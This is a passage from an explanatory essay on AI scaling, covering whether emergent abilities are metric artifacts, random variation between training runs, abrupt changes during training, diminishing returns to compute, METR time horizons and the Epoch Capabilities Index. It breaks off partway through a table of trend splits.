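Du and colleagues then applied two continuous metrics to MMLU and C-Eval. The probability of the right option stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. On a four-option test, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% has a better score, 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. Only scores below 0.75 are evidence of knowledge,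 and the models didn't reach them until the loss fell to about 2.2.

They make the same objection to the LaMDA result. By their reading of the published chart, only the largest LaMDA model beat the Brier score of a random guesser on the four tasks shown. If so, the smooth curve mostly reflects models becoming less confident in wrong answers. Their reading depends on a guess that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the scores by the number of options.

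This is a strong reply to the Brier score evidence, but it doesn't establish that ability jumps. Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve, after which scores climb gradually. Item response theory predicts such a bend just above a guessing floor. The probability of the right option is continuous, but it also flattens near the floor, so it can hide steady gains in ability just as accuracy does. Du and colleagues also didn't try continuous metrics on GSM8K, where guessing matters much less.

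Learning the format of a test may explain part of the threshold on the two exams. A model can know an answer and still fail to match it to the right letter. Learning to match them would be a real change in ability, but a much narrower one than gaining knowledge of 57 subjects at once.

Another objection is that a smooth metric chosen after seeing the results is no use for prediction. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to tell in advance which metrics will show a jump, or when. To do that, a forecaster would have to use results from small models to estimate how often a larger one would get each token right, then calculate how often it would get whole answers right. Schaeffer and colleagues did predict how accuracy would change with answer length, but only for models they could already test.

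Even that method would not be enough for multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found in the 2024 work described above that accuracy also depends on how much probability the model assigns to each wrong option.

A further, practical objection comes from Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 survey, who has argued that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. Someone who needs a correct total gains nothing from a model that gets four digits out of five, and software that almost runs may be worthless. The mirage argument explains how accuracy can rise from 2% to 61% while the error rate per token falls smoothly, but for these users the rise is still a large and real change in what the model can do.

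How much this matters depends on the task. If users can easily check answers and ask again, a model may be useful even at a 2% success rate, so it reaches the practical threshold much earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that the best metric depends on what people want, and say they know of no research on whether human judgments of quality also have thresholds.

### When the same training gives different results

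Most scaling charts show one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They found that the same training could produce a model that had clearly learned a skill or one that clearly hadn't.

In one experiment, 200 small models of each size were trained from different random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. Accuracy could rise steadily or jump as model size increased, depending on the seed. The most common result jumped at a certain size, although the share of successful runs had been growing gradually.

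Some invented numbers show how chance can create a jump. Assume that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%.

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 47.5% | 5% and 90% equally |
| 4 | 70% | 64.5% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

A developer who trains one model at each size would not see the smooth average. About 57% of the time, the five scores would jump once from 5% to 90% and never fall, just as they would if the ability appeared at a fixed size. About 41% of the time, at least one model would score lower than a smaller one.

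The results also fell into two clusters when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, instead of strict marking. The mirage argument therefore does not explain these differences between runs, but they also do not support the idea that an ability always appears at one particular model size.

There did seem to be a minimum model size. With very few layers, no run could add numbers longer than those in its training data. Some runs suddenly succeeded when the number of layers increased from two to three. Most three-layer runs still failed, and the typical model didn't improve until it was larger. Anyone who saw only typical results would therefore have overestimated the size needed to learn the skill.

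Zhao and colleagues also tested real language models. Training these from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5 models, reset the last layers to random values and trained them again on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model fell into two groups. One group scored close to 0% because it had not learned to answer in the required format, while the other scored 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model nearly always learned the format from the same mixture.

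The loss on MMLU answers was split in the same way, and a statistical test showed that the results were very unlikely to have come from a single cluster. The loss on ordinary training text formed only one cluster. Two runs can therefore have similar pretraining loss but very different ability at a particular skill.

An item curve that shows a 50% chance of success at some ability might mean that each model at that ability answers correctly on half its attempts, or that half of those models always succeed and half always fail. One attempt per model isn't enough to tell which is true, so each model has to be asked the same question many times. If the second is true, a gentle curve across many models can hide a sharp difference between any two of them.

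Nobody knows how much large models vary in this way, because developers rarely train one more than once. Resetting the last layers is also an imperfect substitute for a new training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, cites a comparison of training runs with different seeds. Abilities generally appeared at similar stages in those runs, but a few runs differed substantially.

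### Abrupt changes during training

If a model learned each of a thousand skills suddenly, but at different times, its average loss could still fall smoothly. This idea, known as the quantisation hypothesis, would explain why scaling laws hold even if individual skills appear abruptly.

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such changes without choosing skills to test in advance. They split the overall loss by training example and by the direction the model's parameters were moving, then grouped examples whose loss fell at the same time. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, some groups corresponded to the position of a digit and others to carrying. The carrying groups did not show up in the ordinary loss on each example. Some sudden drops will appear by chance among so many curves, so the match with a recognisable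 skill is better evidence than the drops themselves.

The timing of an abrupt change can vary from run to run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned it, while all the models with 160 or 410 million parameters did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing differed between seeds.

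The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Plotting probability can make such a change look more sudden than it was. If the log-odds had risen from −8 to −4 before the jump, the probability would have risen only from 0.03% to 1.8%, which would have looked flat on a chart.

Better evidence comes from inside the models. An attention head is a component that determines which earlier tokens a model uses when it predicts the next one. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and put them into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the increase in probability, so the earlier checkpoint could already do most of the remaining computation but lacked the right attention patterns.

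The researchers found something similar in small models trained on artificial tasks. Longer inputs turned a smooth fall in loss into a long plateau followed by a drop. When they pushed the models towards the correct attention pattern, the plateau nearly vanished. The tasks were elementary and the language models had fewer than 1 billion parameters, so this may not hold for more complex skills or larger models.

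*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) measured how much better models predict a random sequence the second time they see it. The measure is based on loss, so it shows small improvements that would look like a flat line if plotted as probability. In the Pythia models, the advantage rose from 0.02 after about 1.1 billion training tokens to 9.7 after about 2.1 billion. An advantage of 9.7 means the typical probability of the right token was about 16,000 times as high on the second appearance as on the first. This is a very large change for a single doubling of training, although there were no public checkpoints in between to show its exact shape.

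An abrupt change in behaviour can follow a gradual change inside the model. In the Pythia models, one kind of attention head was already forming before the models became good at copying. Howe also trained 30 small models that differed only in their seeds, and the formation of this head predicted when each would learn to copy, typically 975 steps in advance. A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well, but it gave only about 50 steps of warning because it was detecting the jump as it happened.

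The same warning sign gave false alarms in an artificial language where that kind of head had another use. It appeared in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning to copy. Combining it with a second signal removed the false alarms, but finding the right combination required knowing how the skill works.

A precursor needs to pass this kind of test before it counts as a cause or a warning sign. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that in all 54 cases, a change in the models' internal representations came before they learned a hard task. But the models learned hard tasks late in training, so anything that always happens early would also have come first.

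*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes other cases where a sudden change has gradual causes. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and much later, often suddenly, begins to solve new ones. Researchers examining networks that were learning a simple form of arithmetic found that the parts responsible for the general method had been developing throughout the period when performance on new examples seemed flat. In another experiment, many attention heads gradually became better at copying, and their combined effect produced the sharp improvement.

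An abrupt rise in exact-match accuracy may not mean that the model itself changed abruptly. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found that average curves were smooth even though models went suddenly from failure to high accuracy on particular types of puzzle. Each answer had to be completely right to count, so the models might have been improving steadily before their scores rose.

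### How well each claim holds up

Scores can jump while ability rises smoothly. For GPT-3's arithmetic, a larger test and a different way of marking the same answers each removed most of the apparent jump. The same explanation is plausible for many other reported jumps on tests that credit only fully correct answers, but nobody has established how many. A jump reported on such a strict metric, from a small test of a few widely spaced models, is therefore poor evidence of a jump in ability.

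The claim that ability jumps at a particular model size has less support. Small models can differ sharply in whether they have a skill, even on continuous measures, and some skills need a minimum size. Above that minimum, however, the chance of learning the skill tends to grow gradually with size. The question is still open for the largest models, because developers usually train one model at each size and change the data and methods between sizes. A large difference between two of these models may therefore have little to do with size.

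Abrupt changes happen during training, at least when small models learn simple skills such as copying. The changes appear even on continuous measures, and in some experiments, altering the model made them happen earlier. This evidence doesn't cover broad abilities such as writing software or planning, which probably depend on many skills that a model learns at different times.

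## Whether gains from scale are diminishing

Some people look at scaling charts and see progress running out. The argument that extra compute buys less and less has three premises:

1. Each equal gain in loss or test score costs about ten times as much compute as the one before.
2. Equal gains in loss or score are equal gains in ability.
3. A system's usefulness rises in proportion to its ability, measured in this way.

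If all three claims are true, each further unit of usefulness takes ten times the resources of the last, and developers will eventually run out of money, chips or electricity. The claim about resources is well supported. The claim that equal gains in score are equal gains in ability is false for most tests, and whether usefulness grows in proportion to ability depends on the kind of work.

### What each gain costs

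The philosopher Toby Ord argues that returns to scale are poor in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. He starts with a chart that OpenAI published with its reasoning model o1, which plots accuracy on a hard high-school mathematics competition against compute on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rises in a straight line, so each equal gain takes the same multiple of compute. Computer scientists usually treat a problem as intractable if steady gains need exponentially growing resources. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 used about 4 × 10²¹, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so each clear improvement took about 70 times as much compute as the one before.

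Lowering the loss takes even more compute. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so halving it, from 6 to 3 on the original chart, takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. By the matching laws for data and model size, halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as much text or 8,000 times as many parameters, if nothing else limits the model. Ord told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that developers have already achieved one such halving. A second would take another million-fold increase in compute, and he thinks a third is probably out of reach.

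That law has no floor, and adding one makes the required compute rise faster. With the floor of 1.7 used in earlier examples, a model's loss could never fall from 2.0 to 1.0. Ord notes that the later "Chinchilla" scaling study found a curve that bends this way.

However, halving the loss is an arbitrary measure of progress. A model with a loss of 6 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between e⁶, or about 400, equally likely tokens. At a loss of 3, the number is about 20. The same millionfold increase in compute therefore halves the loss and cuts the number of plausible next tokens twentyfold, and neither figure measures how much more able the model has become.

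Ord cites Epoch AI estimates that training compute was growing fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Together these make "effective compute" grow about twelvefold a year. A tenfold increase then takes about 11 months, compared with 20 months from extra hardware alone. Ord argues that more efficient training doesn't change the shape of the curve, because at any given time the next gain still takes the same multiple of the compute used for the last one. He concludes that AI progress has been impressive per year but not per unit of resources.

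The premise about cost holds for test scores only when the test's items are spread widely and evenly in difficulty, as the two invented benchmarks showed earlier.

### Why the last few points count for more

A rise from 90% to 99% looks much smaller than a rise from 50% to 80%, but it is a larger move in log-odds.

| Change in score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds | Failures divided by |
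|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 30 | 1.39 | 2.5 |
| 80% to 90% | 10 | 0.81 | 2 |
| 90% to 99% | 9 | 2.40 | 10 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.9 | 2.31 | 10 |

If all items have the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1, the log-odds column is also the gain in ability. In that case, a model that goes from 90% to 99% has improved 1.7 times as much as one that goes from 50% to 80%. The numbers would be different on a test whose items vary widely in difficulty, and a few faulty items could make a score of 99.9% impossible. Even so, shrinking percentage-point gains near the top of a test are poor evidence that gains in ability are shrinking.

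Measuring ability instead of benchmark scores doesn't refute the argument that returns are diminishing. In the small models Truong and colleagues studied, ability rose roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain took ten times as many additional operations as the one before. To show that returns are not diminishing, someone would have to argue that the value of ability rises much faster than ability does.

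### From step reliability to task length

Long tasks offer such an argument. The earlier formula pⁿ gives the chance of completing n steps without a mistake. Setting it to one half and solving for n gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Chance of success on one step | Log-odds of one step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 7 |
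| 0.99 | 4.6 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 6,931 |

Each row raises step accuracy by a tenth as many percentage points as the row before, but makes the feasible task ten times as long. When step accuracy p is close to 1, the feasible length H is about 0.69 times the odds of success on a step. H therefore grows exponentially with the log-odds, and each additional unit of log-odds makes the feasible task about 2.7 times as long.

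Sinha and colleagues use this formula to argue that benchmarks made of short tasks give an illusion of slowing progress. For H to double from 8 steps to 16, then 32, then 64, step accuracy has to rise from 91.7% to 95.8%, 97.9% and 98.9%, which are gains of 4.1, 2.1 and 1.1 points. Someone who tracked only step accuracy would see each gain shrink to about half the previous one, even though the length of feasible tasks doubled each time.

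They tested the idea with the running-total task described earlier, which required no outside knowledge or planning. Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, had to answer without reasoning first. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake before the 15th turn in more than half its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half the runs to contain a mistake.

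Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect at the start. The improvement did not seem to shrink as models grew, but each model family had at most four sizes, too few to fit a scaling law.

The gap between 15 turns and 69 arises because accuracy fell as the task went on. One cause is the growing amount of text. When Sinha and colleagues gave models with more than 200 billion parameters a record free of errors, accuracy was still near perfect at turn 100, so increasing model size largely fixes that problem. It doesn't fix the effect of the model's own mistakes. A language model learns to produce likely continuations, and after a series of wrong totals, another wrong total may be the likely continuation. Telling models to check their answers did not fully solve this, but removing earlier turns from the prompt helped. Models trained to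 reason at length may have avoided the effect because their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

Reasoning made a larger difference than size when models had to do many additions in a single turn. The researchers measured the longest sum each model could get right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models could not add more than six numbers. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Under the step formula, the 18-fold difference between Gemini and GPT-5 corresponds to step accuracies of 99.81% and 99.99%.

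Sinha and colleagues' task consists of long sums. They describe success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world projects, where the plan may be wrong, several plans may be good, and some mistakes are easy to undo.

### The time horizon as an item response model

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures models' time horizons on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. It explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR uses the geometric mean of their successful times on each task as its length. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve relating the agent's success to task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

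With t for the human time, h for the horizon and β for the slope, the curve is:

P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

This is the two-parameter formula from item response theory, where ability is the logarithm of the horizon and difficulty is the logarithm of the human time. Unlike in the usual version, the difficulties come from timing people instead of from the pattern of the models' answers, and the slope belongs to the model instead of to the item.

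The formula defines one unit of ability as one doubling of the horizon, so if ability rises by a constant amount each year, the horizon grows exponentially. Whether ability does rise steadily is an empirical question.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace an employee for two hours. The people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer or someone in their first week at work, and a person who knew the project would often need much less time. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic marking.

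In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger suite of tasks and new estimates for 14 models.

| | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Doubling time, models since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

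The figure for 2019 onwards barely moved, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. The later figures fell because the new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised those for recent models, by 55% in GPT-5's case. METR attributes this to a slightly different mix of difficulty among the new tasks, so the speed of the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the suite. (Whether horizons really sped up in 2024 is a separate dispute, about the scale itself.)

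Time horizons for individual models are much less certain than the trend. The January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had measured human times, and the rest had estimated times. By May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on this suite.

Errors in the human times need not affect the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

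In the formula, if every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time does not change. But an error that grows with task length would make the doubling time wrong. For example, if METR had timed faster people on the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

METR extended its tests again in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, as described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the best recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months (roughly 110 days). This doubling time falls between the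 January suite's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024.

### The same results as a line and as an exponential

Each agent attempts every task in METR's suite, so it also has an ordinary score, the share of tasks it completed. On that suite, each gain of about six percentage points has corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. Successive models that scored 40%, 46%, 52% and 58% might have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. A chart of their scores would show a straight line and a chart of their horizons would show an exponential curve, though both would come from the same successes and failures.

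The match follows from METR's choice of tasks, whose lengths are spread fairly evenly across doublings of human completion time. Each doubling of the horizon therefore brings a similar share of the suite within reach. At six points per doubling, the full 100 points cover about 17 doublings, from one second to a little over a day. If most of the tasks took between one and four hours, scores would rise by far more than six points per doubling in that range and far less outside it.

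Neither chart can therefore show whether progress is steady or explosive. If scores rise by six points a year, progress is constant in points but accelerating in hours. Treating hours as the true measure of ability leads to odd results. In METR's January estimates, Claude Opus 4 had a time horizon of 101 minutes and Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes. Measured in minutes, the gain between them was more than twice all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.

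Part of the exponential growth in the time horizon may arise because the time a person needs tends to multiply as tasks get harder. A pupil recalls a multiplication fact in a second but may need weeks of study to solve a graduate problem. If equal steps in difficulty multiply human time by equal factors, a system that improves in equal steps will have an exponentially growing horizon. The growth in hours is real, but it doesn't require ability to grow exponentially.

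### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

METR's logistic curve is not the only one that fits its data reasonably well. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed a simpler account, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. The chance of success then halves with each additional horizon of length, as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life:

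P = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the pⁿ formula with minutes of human time as the steps, and it can convert one level of reliability to another. An agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 39 minutes. It would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about 1.7 minutes, which is 1/69 of its horizon. Under this formula, a developer who needs 99% reliability on two-hour tasks must therefore wait for a horizon of 138 hours. That would take about six more doublings, or 22 months at 3.6 months each.

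Ord later changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who found that the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton used a formula with one extra number, κ:

P = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

The rate is constant when κ is 1 and declines when κ is lower. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of what AI agents cost, reports that Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. The next table compares the three curves for an agent with a two-hour horizon. The logistic column assumes a slope of 0.6 per doubling.

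| Human time for the task | Constant failure rate | Declining failure rate (κ = 0.7) | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 96% | 91% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 84% | 77% | 77% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 16% | 23% |
| 32 hours | 0.002% | 0.8% | 8% |

The declining rate and the logistic curve give nearly the same predictions for short tasks, and both predict less success than the constant rate does. The three predictions differ enormously for tasks much longer than the horizon, where success is rare and data are scarce. The choice of formula also matters at high reliability, since 99% success limits tasks to 17 seconds under the declining rate and 36 seconds under the logistic curve, compared with 1.7 minutes under the constant rate.

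A declining failure rate may mean that agents become more dependable as they work on a task, but it can also result from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing per minute on half its tasks and a 5% chance on the rest. The average at the start is 3%. After an hour, the agent has failed on most of the hard tasks, so the remaining runs are mainly easy ones and the average has dropped to about 1.3%, although neither rate has changed.

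METR's data suggest a mixture of this kind. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every such task carried the same risk per minute, nearly all would have had mixed results over many attempts. This may also explain why Sinha and colleagues saw failures become more likely as a task went on, since they followed models through one kind of task, whereas Hamilton's estimates combine many kinds.

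According to *The Half-Life Tax*, larger models have lower failure rates but no systematic difference in the shape parameter κ, so scale extends the horizon without making the decline in success rate beyond it any gentler. An agent with a κ of 0.7 completes 0.8% of tasks 16 times as long as its horizon, while a person with a κ of 0.37 would complete about 14% of tasks 16 times as long as their own.

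Even a modestly longer horizon can greatly reduce the number of attempts a task takes when failures are harmless and successes are easy to recognise. At a constant failure rate, a task four times as long as the horizon takes 16 attempts on average. Doubling the horizon reduces that to four.

### Whether longer tasks are worth more

Sinha and colleagues argue that because employers pay people for their time, a system that can do a task twice as long may be worth twice as much. If so, small gains in step accuracy can bring large gains in value.

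The assumption works best for tasks that can't be split into shorter ones. METR points out that solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. A model with a one-hour horizon can already do that work if someone checks the answers, and extending its horizon to a thousand hours would add little. Debugging a complex system is harder to split up, because each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones.

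Usefulness can also lag behind the time horizon because real work differs from METR's tasks. In follow-up research, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of marking it automatically. The November 2026 tests included tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so gains may be fastest in the work that is easiest to test.

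The largest reported gap comes from Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He converted models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index into METR horizons and compared the results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. At 80% reliability, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best models of September 2026, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

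Some of this gap could come from tasks that no model could complete, such as requests with missing information. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 per doubling, that makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter. Impossible tasks at that rate would explain only part of the 33-fold gap. Converting the index to a horizon also adds error, especially for lengths that METR's older suite could not measure well. Still, a gap this large makes it unsafe to treat a horizon on tidy tasks as a measure of economic value.

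### Diminishing in what, and per unit of what

Returns are diminishing when each additional unit of input adds less output. Returns on compute diminish steeply when measured by loss. They also diminish when measured by ability, at least in small models.

If output is measured by task length, whether returns diminish depends on how much added compute reduces step failures. When steps are already reliable, the task length H is about 0.69 divided by the chance of failing a step. Ten times the compute therefore makes tasks ten times as long only if it cuts step failures to a tenth. If it cuts them by less, length grows more slowly than compute and returns diminish, even though length rises exponentially with step ability. If ten times the compute cut failures by only 11%, as it cuts the loss in the 2020 scaling law, tasks would become 12% longer.

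METR's trend allows a rough calculation for real models. If the horizon is proportional to compute raised to some power, returns are diminishing when that power is below 1 and increasing when it is above 1. The table compares three doubling times with the growth rates that Ord cites, fourfold a year for training compute and twelvefold for effective compute.

| Doubling time of the horizon | Growth of the horizon per year | Power, with training compute as the input | Power, with effective compute as the input |
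|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 1.39 | 0.78 |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 1.67 | 0.93 |

The same trend shows increasing returns in two rows of the training-compute column and diminishing returns in every row of the next column. Counting only training compute attributes the gains from better algorithms to compute. Neither column separates out reinforcement learning or the compute that models use while answering, and the growth rates date from January 2025 or earlier, so the figures for the fastest doubling time are especially rough. The two columns still show that horizons can grow exponentially over time while returns to compute diminish.

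Investors compare the money they spend with the money they earn. In his essay for Forethought, Ord allows that financial returns could rise much faster than technical measures of quality. If revenue grew faster than spending, each extra dollar would earn more than the last, which would explain why a few companies invest as much as they can. Even with diminishing returns, a very expensive training run could pay for itself if the resulting system could do a large share of human work. The next tenfold increase in compute may add little revenue for a company that sells short, easily checked answers, but may make the product possible for a company that sells week-long software projects.

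## What a unit of ability means, and claims of acceleration

A claim that AI progress is speeding up compares gains made at different times, so it needs a unit of ability. Percentage points and hours of human working time can both distort steady gains, so many analysts use a capability index, which gives each model a single ability score estimated from its results on many benchmarks. Several teams have used such an index to estimate that the pace of progress roughly doubled, either in 2024 or since late 2025. Their estimates assume that one point on the index represents the same amount of ability at every level.

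### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew out of the ability scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025. It applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 points. On WeirdML, where models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems, the slope is 0.08, and a model needs about 35 more points of capability to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, which consists of puzzles, the slope is 0.21, and the same rise takes about 13 points.

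Most models have scores on only a few benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The formula can still compare two models that have no benchmark in common, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks.

| Model | Score on test 1 | Score on test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | not tested |
| Y | 88% | 27% |
| Z | not tested | 73% |

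Suppose both tests have a slope of 1 and test 1 has a difficulty of 0. X then has an ability of 0 and Y an ability of 2. Y scored 27% on test 2, which puts Y 1 unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. Z is 1 unit above that difficulty, at 4. The formula then predicts that Z would score 98% on test 1 and X would score 5% on test 2. In practice the slopes are also unknown, so each new test needs at least two linking models. An error in a test's slope carries over to the ability estimate of every model measured mainly by that test.

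The zero and the unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0, which gave GPT-5 an ability of 2.65. Epoch AI later rescaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

The first version fitted values to the observed scores, with a penalty that discouraged extreme values. In 2026, Epoch AI moved to a Bayesian version, which starts with broad assumptions about every unknown and uses the scores to narrow them. It estimates noise separately for each benchmark and includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Each model gets an average estimate and a 90% interval, except for the two models that define the scale. The intervals are calculated as if the logistic formula were correct, so they don't include uncertainty about the formula itself.

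Neither version uses training compute, so any relation between compute and the index is an empirical finding. Meta's first LLaMA models allow a rough check, because Meta published their sizes and how much text they were trained on. The largest took about 14 times as much compute as the smallest. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the four models score 96, 100, 107 and 110, from smallest to largest, or about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

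The Qwen2.5-Coder models from Alibaba fit a straight line less well. Going from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters added 20 points, while 3 to 32 billion added only 12. The smallest model's interval runs from 63 to 99, so the slowdown may be noise. It could also come from the index itself, if a point near the bottom represents a smaller gain in ability than a point higher up.

### Estimates of the speed-up

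Epoch AI used the index to look for a change of pace among 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record, with the lines meeting at whichever date gave the closest fit. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.85. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

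The bent line fit the records better than a single straight line, even after a penalty for its two extra parameters. The same was true in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the penalty. But trying thousands of possible dates for the bend makes it easier to find one by chance, so the penalty may have been too small. Epoch also did not compare the bent line with a smooth curve.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight trend shapes, including smooth curves, on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. The main test was how well each shape, once fitted to earlier results, predicted those of the next six months.

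A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, best described progress on the first three measures. Reasoning models began at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well.

A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect acceleration reliably. The three measures that did show acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers.

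In Epoch's September 2026 update, reasoning models gain 14 points a year on the public index and other models gain 6. A straight line fits the reasoning models well. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 162.5 in June 2026, when the line predicted 162.0. The index therefore shows one change of pace, around 2024, and no sign of a second by summer 2026.

Anthropic found a later bend in its own version of the index, which is based largely on internal benchmarks. It reported the results in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model's testing. For each split, it divided the trend at an earlier model and compared the slopes on either side. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the release, lists the slopes for two of the splits, and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card, adds those for a third.

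| Trend split at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
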